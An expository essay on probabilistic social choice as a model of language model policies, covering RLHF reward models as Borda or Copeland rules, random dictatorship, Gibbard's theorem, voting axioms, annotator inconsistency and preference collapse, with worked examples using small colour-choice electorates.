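# Probabilistic social choice and lotteries as models of language model policies

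## Language models as lotteries over answers

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group with differing preferences can reach one decision. Most of its rules select a single winner. A smaller branch, probabilistic social choice, studies rules that return a *lottery*, which assigns each option a probability of being chosen in a random draw. Economists began to study these rules formally in the 1960s. Machine learning researchers have recently taken them up because a large language model also produces its answers by random draw.

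Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for a fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over complete answers. Researchers call this distribution the *policy* and write π(a) for the probability of answer a. Suppose the prompt asks for a favourite colour and allows only red, green and blue. A policy with π(red) = 0.5, π(green) = 0.3 and π(blue) = 0.2 is a lottery in the textbook sense. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) defines a lottery as a function from the alternatives to numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to one.

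Any probability distribution over a finite set is a lottery, so a language model's distribution over a finite set of answers is trivially one. The correspondence becomes interesting when the probabilities depend on a population's preferences.

### From comparisons to a policy

Pretraining fits a model to a large body of text. Developers then adjust it with human judgements, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a function r that gives each answer a score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores: P(a beats b) =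 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). They then optimise the policy π to maximise the average of r(a) under π, minus τ · KL(π, π_ref). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π is from the reference model π_ref, which is the model they started with, and τ sets the weight of this penalty. Other methods replace the reward model with a preference model, which estimates P(a beats b) separately for each pair, and optimise the policy against that.

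We can read this pipeline as an election for one fixed prompt, whose possible answers are the *alternatives*. Each *voter* is an annotator, or a member of the population that the annotators represent, and ranks all the alternatives without ties. The *profile* σ gives the share of voters who hold each ranking. Three alternatives have six possible rankings, so their profile consists of six numbers. The profile determines the *pairwise preference function* P(a beats b), which is the total share of voters who rank a above b. The *margin* of a over b is m(a, b) = P(a beats b) − P(b beats a).

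Several earlier papers treated alignment as a voting problem. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) takes the alternatives to be all texts up to some maximum length, the voters to be the people who supplied the comparison data, and the trained policy to be the collective choice. Since the policy depends on the voters' preferences and is a distribution over texts, training implements a *probabilistic social choice function*, a map from profiles to lotteries. On this view a developer has two separate jobs, choosing a function with good properties and pushing the model's distribution towards that function's output.

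The probabilistic social choice function here is the training procedure, which could have received other data. A finished model is one value of that function, the lottery returned for the profile that supplied the data. The training procedure never receives the profile itself, because nobody ranks all possible texts. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore split the map from profiles to policies into two steps. The profile determines the pairwise preference function, and a learning algorithm turns it into a policy. In their terms, an algorithm *implements* a probabilistic social choice function if the two steps together give that function's lottery for every profile. This restricts which functions can be implemented, because different profiles can produce identical pairwise preferences.

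Even the pairwise preference function is an idealisation. Annotators compare a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and Halpern and colleagues note that the learned model has to generalise to unseen answers, unseen prompts and people who provided no labels. Exact statements about which voting rule a training method follows generally set these problems aside by assuming unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to fit them.

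### Two profiles

Two small electorates are enough to separate most of the rules of interest. Both use the answers red (R), green (G) and blue (B).

The first comes from Maura-Rivero and colleagues and has five voters. From best to worst, two voters rank the answers R, G, B and three rank them B, R, G. Each entry below is the number of voters who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| Five voters | R | G | B |
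|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 5 | 2 |
| G | 0 | – | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | – |

A majority prefers B to R, and a majority prefers B to G. This makes B a *Condorcet winner*, an alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. B wins each contest by a margin of only 1/5, while all five voters prefer R to G, a margin of 1.

The second electorate has eleven voters. Five rank R, G, B; four rank G, B, R; and two rank B, R, G. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) uses the same three rankings, in different proportions, to illustrate majority cycles.

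| Eleven voters | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 7 | 5 |
| G | 4 | – | 9 |
| B | 6 | 2 | – |

Here R beats G by 7 to 4, G beats B by 9 to 2, and B beats R by 6 to 5. The margins are 3/11, 7/11 and 1/11. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter ranks the answers consistently. Whichever answer a model gives, there is another that most voters prefer.

Such cycles should be rare in political elections. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) cite a good deal of evidence that most real electorates have a Condorcet winner. They also cite simulations with fifteen voters in which the chance of a Condorcet winner falls from 98 percent with three alternatives to 59 percent with fifty. An open-ended prompt has far more than fifty possible answers, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues concede that a single text preferred by a majority to every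 other text is probably rare.

### Disagreement or noise

Treating training data as a profile assumes that conflicting labels reflect disagreement between people. If 60 percent of the labels favour B over R, then 60 percent of voters are taken to prefer B. Reward modelling has usually relied on a different assumption, which is also consistent with these labels. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, annotators are interchangeable and share one underlying judgement, and their conflicting labels are noisy observations of that judgement.

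There are good reasons to think much disagreement between annotators is real. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarises research on language annotation that traces disagreement to ambiguous text, subjective interpretation and plural values rather than measurement error. Ambiguity is still a difficult case, because two annotators who read a question differently may rank the answers differently without disagreeing about anything.

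The more serious challenge is that annotators do not always agree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identified 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored in PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers. In 136 of those pairs, about a fifth, the two scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rate was 36 percent in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings in which prompts could be matched only more loosely. Comparing two answers directly is arguably easier than scoring them, but people are inconsistent at that too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 paper on how models use stored memories, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68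 percent of them. The figure was 74 percent when the first verdict had been "much better" and 59 percent when it had been "slightly better".

As a rough model, suppose each voter has a true preference and accidentally reports the opposite with the same probability each time, independently. A retest agreement of 68 percent then implies an error rate of 20 percent, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In the five-voter profile, the unanimous preference for R over G would appear as an 80 to 20 split, and the 60 percent majority for B over R would appear as 56 percent. These errors shrink every margin to 0.6 of its true size but leave every majority in place. Given enough data, they therefore don't change the result of a rule that uses only the winner of each pair. But a rule that converts shares into probabilities would choose G over R one time in five, though no voter prefers G.

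Seventy-five comparisons is a small number, and real errors are less regular than this. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms also rated content as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Such bias can overturn majorities as well as shrink them. It is therefore safest to assume that labels record stable rankings when people hold firm views about the answers, and least safe when they barely care about the choice. The axioms of voting theory apply to any set of rankings, so satisfying them does not correct errors in the rankings themselves.

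### Why voting theory has lotteries at all

Ties are the simplest reason to use a lottery. Brandt points out that when one voter prefers R to B and another prefers B to R, no rule can name a single winner and meet two modest standards of fairness, *anonymity* and *neutrality*. Anonymity means that it does not matter which voter holds which ranking, and neutrality means that it does not matter which alternative has which name. Swapping the two voters' rankings has the same effect as swapping the names R and B, so a rule that meets both standards must choose R and B with equal probability.

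A perfectly balanced cycle is a tie in the same sense. If three voters have the rankings R, G, B; G, B, R; and B, R, G, then renaming red as green, green as blue and blue as red produces the same three rankings. An anonymous and neutral rule must therefore give each colour probability one third. The eleven-voter cycle lacks this symmetry, so anonymity and neutrality no longer determine the probabilities, and theorists need other reasons to prefer one lottery over another.

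Even with two alternatives, the best rule is debatable. One rule follows the majority and tosses a coin only at an exact tie. Another gives each alternative a probability equal to its share of the vote. Fishburn and Gehrlein (1977) compared the two and found that each has attractive properties that the other lacks. Simple majority satisfies more voters on average. The proportional lottery gives the minority a chance of winning, but it sometimes imposes an outcome that most people voted against.

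The fairness case for lotteries is older. Its best-known illustration is the 101 Club, from Zeckhauser's *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* (1969). The club has fifty football fanatics, fifty ballet lovers and one lover of musicals, and must choose a single entertainment for everyone. Each large faction likes the musical only slightly more than the other faction's favourite, so the musical beats either rival by 51 to 50 in a pairwise vote. An even lottery between football and ballet would beat the musical by 100 to 1, because both large factions would prefer a half chance of their favourite to the certainty of a musical they barely tolerate.

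Zeckhauser then showed that putting lotteries on the ballot can create another cycle. Suppose the lone musical lover prefers ballet to football. Then ballet for certain beats the lottery by 51 to 50, the lottery beats the musical by 100 to 1, and the musical beats ballet by 51 to 50. He showed more generally that no lottery can win a majority against every alternative and every other lottery.

*Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (Fishburn, 1984) avoids this problem by constructing a lottery that is socially at least as good as every other. It compares two lotteries by drawing one alternative from each and averaging the margin between them over all possible draws, rather than by asking each voter which lottery is better. For lotteries p and q, this *expected margin* is the sum of p(a) · q(b) · m(a, b) over all pairs of alternatives a and b. There is always a lottery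 that no other lottery beats by this measure, and theorists call it a maximal lottery. Brandl and colleagues observe that Zeckhauser's intransitivity disappears when lotteries are compared this way.

The 101 Club example also loses its point. The musical beats football and ballet by one vote each, so it now beats the even lottery between them by one vote as well. The strong feelings of a hundred members no longer count, because margins record only which option each member prefers. For language models, this fairly reflects the data, since a choice between two answers doesn't show how much the annotator cared.

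Brandl and colleagues grant that choosing a president by lottery would be highly controversial, but they think chance suits small, recurring decisions, such as where colleagues eat lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. They add that a lottery can be read as a way to divide something, such as airtime or a budget, rather than as a gamble. Both points apply to a model that answers the same question for many users, where π(a) is roughly the fraction of users who receive answer a, although each user still gets a single draw.

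### The axioms

Theorists compare voting rules by *axioms*, conditions that a rule satisfies only if it meets them on every profile. We write Φ for the rule and π = Φ(σ) for the lottery it returns.

Defining a profile as a list of shares guarantees anonymity, because the list does not record who holds which ranking. But anonymity can fail in actual training data. If one annotator labels ten times as many pairs as another and every label counts equally, the first has ten times the weight of the second.

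*Pareto efficiency* concerns unanimous preferences. Brandt gives the usual version, *ex post efficiency*, which requires π(b) = 0 if every voter prefers a to b. Kim and colleagues require only that π(a) ≥ π(b). In the five-voter profile, everyone prefers R to G, so ex post efficiency rules out G, while the weaker condition allows a policy that returns R and G equally often. The difference matters for language models generally, since their output distributions normally give every text a nonzero probability, even one that every voter ranks below another.

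*Condorcet consistency* requires π(a) = 1 whenever a is a Condorcet winner. In the five-voter profile, the policy must therefore always answer B. The eleven-voter profile has no Condorcet winner, so the condition doesn't constrain π there.

*Proportionality*, in the form that Kim and colleagues give it, requires π(a) ≥ α · w(a) for every alternative a. Here w(a) is the *first-choice share*, the share of voters who rank a first, and α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that may depend on the profile. At α = 1 the probabilities must equal the first-choice shares exactly, because both sum to one. Lower places in the rankings have no effect. Proportionality conflicts with Condorcet consistency in the five-voter example. Two of the five voters rank R first, so proportionality requires that R have some probability, while Condorcet consistency requires that R have none. No training method can therefore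 give a developer a policy that both mirrors the population and settles on the majority's answer.

*Monotonicity* requires that π(a) not fall when some voters move a up in their rankings and change nothing else. For example, if one of the two voters who put B last in the five-voter profile moves it up to second place, B must be at least as likely as before.

A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can gain by misreporting their ranking. Lotteries make a gain harder to define, because a voter's ranking of R, G and B does not reveal whether they would trade a guaranteed G for an even chance of R or B. The strict version in Brandt's survey therefore considers every assignment of utilities u that agrees with the voter's true ranking. If σ is the profile when the voter reports truthfully and σ′ is the profile when they misreport, the average of each such u under Φ(σ) must be at least its average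 under Φ(σ′). A rule fails if any voter could gain by lying under even one such u, and critics may fairly think this too strict. Weaker versions count a lie as a violation only when it pays under every utility assignment that fits the ranking, or only when it changes the outcome in some especially clear-cut way.

The remaining two axioms compare different elections. *Population consistency* requires that if two separate groups of voters each yield the lottery π, the combined group also yields π. Formally, if Φ(σ′) = Φ(σ″) = π, then Φ(λσ′ + (1 − λ)σ″) = π for any λ between 0 and 1. For example, if a developer hires annotators through two firms and each firm's data would produce the same policy, the pooled data must also produce that policy.

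Several answers are clones if no voter ranks any other answer between them. *Clone consistency* requires that adding or removing clones of one answer leave the probabilities of all answers that are not clones of it unchanged. A stronger condition, *composition consistency*, also requires the clones to divide their combined probability as the rule would if they were the only alternatives.

Clones are common in generated text. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a model asked for candidate answers tends to produce many wordings of a few underlying replies, and the number of wordings each reply gets depends largely on chance in sampling. Clones need not be equally good. In the five-voter profile, R and G are neighbours in both rankings, so they are clones, even though every voter prefers R to G. Clone consistency therefore requires B to have the same probability whether or not G is available.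 The eleven-voter profile contains no clones, since each pair of colours has the third between them in one of the three rankings.

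## Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship draws one voter at random and returns that voter's first choice. It is called a dictatorship because the drawn voter decides alone. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes a version in which one ballot is pulled from a hat and whatever it ranks first is chosen. A language model would follow the rule if it answered each prompt as though it had picked an annotator at random and written that annotator's favorite answer.

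An alternative is chosen exactly when the drawn voter ranks it first. If every voter is equally likely to be drawn, the alternative's probability equals its share of first choices, π(a) = w(a). In the five-voter profile, two voters rank R first and three rank B first, so the lottery is R 2/5, B 3/5 and G 0. In the eleven-voter profile, it is R 5/11, G 4/11 and B 2/11. Both lotteries would stay the same if every voter swapped their second and third choices.

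Pairwise comparisons do not always determine first-choice shares. Preference matching, the closest training method, reproduces these shares only under further assumptions about how voters rank the answers. For now, we assume the developer knows the shares.

In the weighted version of random dictatorship, voter i is chosen with a fixed probability λᵢ. These weights sum to one, and π(a) is the total weight of the voters who rank a first. The rule is anonymous if the weights are equal, and it is an ordinary dictatorship if one voter has all the weight.

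### Why voters have no reason to lie

A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome, so voters do best to rank their true favourite first. Voter i's expected utility is λᵢ times the utility of their reported first choice, plus terms that depend only on other people's ballots. Reporting anything except the true favourite lowers the first term and doesn't change the others. This holds for every assignment of utilities consistent with the voter's ranking, so the rule is strategyproof in the strict sense.

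If the alternative with the most first choices won outright, R would win in the eleven-voter profile with five votes, but the four voters who rank R last could elect B, their second choice, by pretending it was their favourite. Under random dictatorship, the same pretence would only move a probability of 4/11 from their first choice to their second.

Another strategyproof rule, one of Gibbard's examples, draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. A voter who misreports their preference between the two can only help the one they like less. In the five-voter profile, this rule gives B a probability of 2/3 and R a probability of 1/3. But if all five voters ranked R first, the rule would still draw G and B one time in three and return an answer that everyone likes less than R.

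### Gibbard's theorem

Random dictatorship never selects an alternative that every voter ranks below some other one, because the drawn voter ranks the selected alternative first. By the theorem, if there are at least three alternatives and voters rank them without ties, every strategyproof and ex post efficient rule is a random dictatorship. The voters' weights may be unequal, but they do not depend on the ballots. If the rule is also anonymous, the weights must be equal. Gibbard credits this result to Hugo Sonnenschein and derives it from a more general theorem about strategyproof rules.

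The proof of the general theorem involves one voter swapping two neighbouring alternatives, x and y, on their ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, the swap can only move probability between x and y. If it changed the total probability of the alternatives ranked above them, a voter who valued those alternatives at nearly 1 and everything else at nearly 0 would gain by dishonestly making or undoing the swap. Any probability that moves must go to the alternative that has risen.

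Gibbard then proves that the amount moved is the sum of two terms. One depends only on the ballot of the voter who makes the swap, and the other only on how the voters rank x against y. The whole rule is therefore equivalent to picking a simpler rule at random, with probabilities that do not depend on the ballots. Each simpler rule is either *unilateral*, where only one voter's ballot counts, or *duple*, where only two particular alternatives can win.

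Ex post efficiency eliminates the duple rules. If only x and y can win, the rule must return one of them even when everyone prefers some third alternative z to both. This step needs a third alternative, because with only two, majority rule is both strategyproof and efficient.

A unilateral rule can remain in the mixture only if it always picks its voter's favourite. Suppose voter k prefers x to y. If every other voter also preferred x to y, efficiency would require the rule to give y probability zero. The rule depends only on k's ballot, which hasn't changed, so it must give y probability zero whatever the others prefer. The same argument rules out every alternative below k's first choice, which leaves a mixture of dictatorships.

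The theorem uses the strict definition of strategyproofness, but weakening it brings only limited gains. If n − k of the n voters rank an answer first, random dictatorship gives that answer probability (n − k)/n. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* considers voters who are close to indifferent between their first and second choices. As the gap between those choices shrinks to zero, no strategyproof and ex post efficient rule can guarantee the answer a noticeably higher probability. Such utilities are plausible for annotators, who often see several good answers to the same prompt.

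Relaxing efficiency does not easily avoid random dictatorship either. According to *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022), the more ex post efficiency we demand of a strategyproof rule, the closer it must be to a random dictatorship. The strategyproof rule that gives Condorcet winners the highest guaranteed probability instead draws a random pair of alternatives and picks the one the majority prefers. A Condorcet winner wins whenever it is in the pair, which happens with probability 2/m for m alternatives, or two thirds for three answers and 4 percent for fifty.

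Gibbard regarded mixtures of unilateral and duple rules as "grossly defective" ways to make community decisions, and saw the theorem as bad news. Brandl and colleagues call the theorem much more positive than the corresponding result for rules without chance, which allows only ordinary dictatorships. Giving each voter an equal chance of deciding is at least fair, and economists use such draws to assign objects to people.

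### The remaining axioms

Random dictatorship satisfies proportionality in its strongest form, with α = 1. It is also monotone, because moving an alternative up in some voters' rankings either raises its first-choice share or leaves it unchanged. It satisfies population consistency because merging two groups of voters averages their first-choice shares, so if both groups have the same lottery, the merged group has it too.

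Joining the electorate also makes a voter strictly better off, unless their favourite was already certain to win, because their vote shifts some probability to that favourite and reduces the probability of every other outcome in proportion. Very few rules have this property, which would be useful to a developer who relies on volunteers.

The rule isn't Condorcet consistent, since it gives B, the Condorcet winner of the five-voter profile, a probability of only 3/5.

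Random dictatorship satisfies clone consistency. If a developer adds a variant of R, some people who ranked R first may now prefer the variant, but everyone else's first choice is unaffected, so the other answers keep their probabilities. Composition consistency fails, as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) confirms for electorates with a finite number of voters. For example, if the three B voters in the five-voter profile instead ranked the colours B, G, R, then R and G would still be clones with a combined probability of 2/5, but a majority of the electorate would prefer G to R. If only R and G were available, random dictatorship would give G 3/5 and R 2/5. Composition consistency therefore requires G to have 6/25 and R 4/25. The actual lottery gives R the full 2/5 and G nothing, because only the two voters who rank both colours above B affect how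 that probability is divided. One could defend this as giving the choice between red and green to the people who want one of them.

### The lost compromise

Ex post efficiency requires every answer that the lottery might select to be efficient. Even when a lottery meets this condition, every voter may prefer a different lottery.

Suppose a prompt asks about a disputed policy. Answers a and b argue for opposite sides, and c explains both. One voter ranks them a, c, b and the other ranks them b, c, a. Random dictatorship returns a and b with probability 1/2 each and never returns c, because c is nobody's first choice. If each voter values their favourite answer at 1, the opposing one at 0 and c at 0.8, the lottery has an expected value of 0.5 for each of them, so both would be better off with c for certain.

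Gibbard uses a compromise of this kind to prove a second result. A lottery is *ex ante efficient* if no other lottery gives every voter higher expected utility. With at least three alternatives, a strategyproof rule whose lotteries are always ex ante efficient must make one fixed person the dictator. If two or more voters had some weight, we could choose their utilities so that all of them preferred a guaranteed compromise to the draw. *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* (Brandt, 2026) cites a 1980 theorem by the economist Aanund Hylland that gives the same conclusion even when voters report their preferences over lotteries as well as over alternatives.

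If both voters reported c as their favourite, each would get 0.8 instead of the 0.5 they get by being honest. But each does better by being honest, whatever the other does. If the second voter reports c, the first gets 0.8 by also reporting c and 0.9 by reporting a. If the second voter reports b, the first gets 0.4 by reporting c and 0.5 by reporting a. Strategyproofness ensures that no voter gains by lying alone, but voters may still gain by lying together, as these two would.

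A defender of random dictatorship can reply that the rankings alone don't show that c is better. If both voters valued c at 0.3, they would both prefer the draw. According to Brandt's survey of the field, random dictatorship satisfies an intermediate standard called *SD-efficiency* (for stochastic dominance) when rankings are strict. This means that no other lottery is at least as good for every voter, and better for some, under all the utilities that fit their rankings. The complaint about the compromise therefore depends on strength of preference, which the ballots don't record.

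That reply is fair for two voters, but it becomes much weaker as the number of voters grows. If three voters have the rankings a, d, b, c; b, d, c, a; and c, d, a, b, random dictatorship gives a, b and c probability 1/3 each and d probability 0. Yet d is a Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by two votes to one. Each voter also prefers d to the drawn option two times in three. With a hundred voters who all have different favourites and all rank d second, d wins every pairwise contest by 99 to 1. If each voter values their own favourite at 1, d at 0.8 and everyone else's favourite at 0, the draw has an expected value of 0.01 for each voter.

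Open-ended prompts plausibly resemble this case more than the choice between two sides. Few annotators would agree on a single ideal text, and random dictatorship always gives the same answer only if everyone has the same first choice. Brandl and colleagues note that it randomises over all the alternatives in almost all elections. A model that followed this rule could spread its output over hundreds of different people's favourite answers and never give the answer that nearly everyone would have been happy with.

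Annotators may well have no preference between two paraphrases, in which case they may not have a single first choice. The usual extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties, *random serial dictatorship*, puts the voters in a random order and lets each in turn narrow the remaining alternatives down to the ones they like best. It remains strategyproof and ex post efficient. But *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension to rankings with ties can be both strategyproof and efficient at the level of lotteries, even under a much weaker notion of strategyproofness. Drawing a single answer by random serial dictatorship is easy, but calculating the exact probabilities is computationally intractable in general, so a developer who imitated the procedure would struggle to write down the policy it defines.

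### Extreme minorities

The strictest reading of proportionality can lead a model to give harmful answers. Suppose one voter in a thousand wants a model to give dangerous advice about a child's fever. Random dictatorship gives that advice to one in a thousand parents who ask, even if the other 999 voters rank it last, because the rule counts only first choices.

Kim and colleagues prove that members of a group cannot push the probability of their shared first choice above the group's share of the population, however they misreport their rankings. An organised faction of 0.1 percent can therefore give its preferred answer a probability of at most 0.1 percent. This is an advantage over rules that let a small group decide the outcome. However, the rest of the population also cannot lower the probability of the faction's answer below 0.1 percent, whatever ballots they cast.

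An obvious repair is to drop every answer with less than, say, 1 percent of the first choices and rescale the others. The repaired rule is still ex post efficient, so by Gibbard's theorem it cannot be strategyproof. Someone whose favourite falls below the cutoff has no influence with an honest ballot, but can gain some by ranking a more popular answer first. The rule would also drop the answers of small, harmless minorities, not only the dangerous ones.

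The better reply is for the developer to exclude dangerous advice before the draw. Random dictatorship then draws a voter and selects that voter's favourite among the remaining answers. If the developer excluded B in the eleven-voter profile, the two voters who rank it first would count towards their second choice, R, and the lottery would become R 7/11 and G 4/11. The rule keeps all its properties within the restricted set of answers.

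It matters whether inadmissible answers are removed before or after the draw. Suppose the developer trains a policy on the full set of answers and then blocks B whenever the model produces it, resampling until another answer appears. The probabilities 5/11 and 4/11 become 5/9 and 4/9, and the two B voters no longer have any influence. They could regain it by claiming that R was their favourite, so the rule is no longer strategyproof when the filter is applied at the end. A person whose first choice is inadmissible should still have their other preferences counted, which requires restricting the answers before the draw.

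This reply deals well with the fever example, where hardly anyone thinks that medical advice should reflect the distribution of opinion. But somebody has to decide which answers are admissible, and random dictatorship cannot make that decision, since it would give the extreme minority its usual share of the draws. If the developer decides, voters cannot get an excluded answer even when they all want it, so the procedure is no longer ex post efficient over the full set of answers. If the decision depends on the ballots, Gibbard's theorem applies to the two stages together, so any such procedure that ever denies a voter's first choice its share must give up either strategyproofness or ex post efficiency.

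Another approach would limit harm directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies models that make many choices between two options, each affecting a whole population. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome. It proves that a single model can then give everyone the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship, exactly or to any desired accuracy, so the developer need not draw a new dictator each time. It also derives methods for maximising total welfare subject to a cap on the harm to any person or group. A cap could keep out dangerous advice without a list of forbidden texts, but the developer would have to measure how much each outcome matters to each person. This approach also replaces random dictatorship with a rule that weighs people's utilities against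 one another.

The concession is more damaging for contested opinions. People who disagree about religion or immigration often disagree about which views are extreme, so whoever draws the line decides part of the question that the lottery was supposed to settle fairly. If the set of admissible answers is narrow, the policy is proportional only among views that the developer already accepts. If the set is wide, safety depends heavily on the filter, because under random dictatorship any dangerous answer that gets past it receives its full share of the output. A majority vote between answers would usually reject an answer that 99.9 percent of voters rank last, even if the filter missed it.

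## Reward scores from comparisons: maximizing them and matching them

Random dictatorship needs first choices, whereas reward modelling uses pairwise comparisons to give each answer a Bradley–Terry score r(a). A developer can maximize the scores by training the policy always to give the highest-scoring answer, which amounts to following a voting method called the *Borda rule*. Alternatively, the developer can use *preference matching*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(a)).

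### What the scores measure

Assume that the developer has unlimited comparisons, compares every pair equally often and can give each answer any score at all. Let σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), so that σ(r(a) − r(b)) is the Bradley–Terry probability that a beats b. Fitting minimizes the loss

L(r) = − Σ P(a beats b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different answers. The derivative of L with respect to r(a) is the sum, over every other answer b, of σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a beats b). At the minimum this derivative is zero, so

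Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a beats b), with both sums over b.

The fitted scores therefore reproduce each answer's total win rate, though they may give the wrong win rates for individual pairs. In the five-voter profile, the fitted model gives R a 58 percent chance of beating B and an 82 percent chance of beating G. The true figures are 40 and 100 percent, which add up to the same total of 140.

The right-hand side, multiplied by the number of voters, is the *Borda count* of a, the total number of times voters rank a above another answer. Adding σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides turns the left-hand side into f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all answers b, including a. The function f is the same for every answer and strictly increasing, so one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

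Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments and list several later rediscoveries, including one by Bradley and Terry. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF. Their theorem covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. Instructions vary in a widely used Anthropic dataset, which pools comparisons by people judging helpfulness with comparisons by people judging harmlessness. A reward model trained on both ranks responses by Borda count across the two tasks as well as across people.

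For some profiles, no finite scores minimize the loss. For example, if every voter ranks a first, the loss keeps falling as r(a) grows. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared scores, which guarantees a unique finite solution. The penalty adds another increasing function of r(a) to the left-hand side, so the scores still follow the Borda order.

### Maximizing the scores

Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average score puts all its probability on the Borda winner. In the five-voter profile, the Borda counts are R 7, B 6 and G 2, so the model always answers R, although three of the five voters rank B first. B beats R by 3 to 2, which gives B one more point than R. But R beats G by 5 to 0 and B beats G by only 3 to 2, so R gets two more points than B from the comparisons with G. If the developer removed G, which no voter ranks first, the model would always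 answer B.

In the eleven-voter profile, the counts are G 13, R 12 and B 8. The model always answers G, although seven of the eleven voters prefer R to G.

The argument for the Borda rule is that it favours broadly acceptable answers. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring the compromise that no group strongly objects to, and they report the classic complaint that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. It does well in the case where random dictatorship did worst. When a hundred voters with different favourites all rank d second, a policy that maximizes the scores always returns d.

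A less attractive feature is that the winner depends on which answers the developer compares. Developers usually sample these from the model, so opponents sampled more often carry more weight in the win rates. Suppose both answers in each comparison are drawn independently from the model, and a fraction g of the draws are G. If a comparison of identical answers counts as half a win, R's average win rate exceeds B's by 0.5g − 0.1. The same five voters therefore elect R if G makes up more than a fifth of the samples, and B if it makes up less. This weighting can shift during training because, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, the model changes as developers collect data.

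### Taking a majority vote first

A developer who collects several labels for each pair can keep only the majority label. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this. Every P(a beats b) then becomes 0 or 1, and the scores derived above rank the answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is the *Copeland rule*. In the five-voter profile, B wins two contests, R one and G none, so B has the highest score. In the eleven-voter profile, each answer wins one contest, so all three scores are equal.

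Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that fitting scores to majority verdicts always ranks a Condorcet winner first. The proof needs a penalty like the one above, because a Condorcet winner wins all its majority verdicts and its score would otherwise grow without limit. The drawback of this method is that a 5–0 verdict counts no more than a 3–2 verdict.

They also use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite failing most of the voting axioms. Because labels are expensive, they assume that each pair of answers receives exactly one label. Every observed share is then already 0 or 1, so unmodified RLHF follows the Copeland rule. If the labels contain a Condorcet winner, that answer gets the highest score.

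A Condorcet winner among the labels need not be one in the population. Suppose the developer draws a separate voter from the five-voter profile for each of the three pairs. R always beats G, while B beats each of the others with probability 3/5, so B is the population's Condorcet winner. But R wins among the labels 40 percent of the time, slightly more often than B, which wins 36 percent of the time. The labels form a cycle in the remaining 24 percent.

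The assumption also allows one person to label every pair for a prompt. OpenAI has described a similar procedure, in which each labeller ranks between four and nine answers. When one person labels every pair, the labels reproduce that person's ranking, and their first choice gets the highest score. For that prompt, the method is a random dictatorship in which the dictator is drawn only once, when the developer assigns the labeller, so every user gets that person's favourite answer.

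Neither case describes a real reward model very well, because a neural network gives similar scores to similar prompts. It effectively pools different labellers' judgements on related questions, so the shares are between 0 and 1 again and the Borda rule applies. The one-label assumption probably explains less of RLHF's success than the theorem suggests.

### Preference collapse

With only two answers, Borda, Copeland and simple majority pick the same winner, and maximizing the score puts all the probability on it, so even a 51 to 49 split produces a model that always gives the same answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the proportions matter when a question has no single correct answer. For example, a restaurant chain that asks about a new vegan dish needs to know whether 20 or 90 percent of its customers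 want one.

The KL penalty in standard RLHF stops the policy from concentrating completely, but it doesn't restore the proportions. The optimal policy under the penalty is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/τ).

Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer *b* to *a*, but the reference model produces *a* 99 times as often as *b*. With τ = 1, the trained model still produces *a* 66 times as often, or 98.5 percent of the time. A smaller τ reduces the influence of the reference model but exaggerates the voters' preferences. With τ = 0.1 and a reference model that produces both equally often, the trained model produces *b* 98.3 percent of the time, although only 60 percent of voters prefer it.

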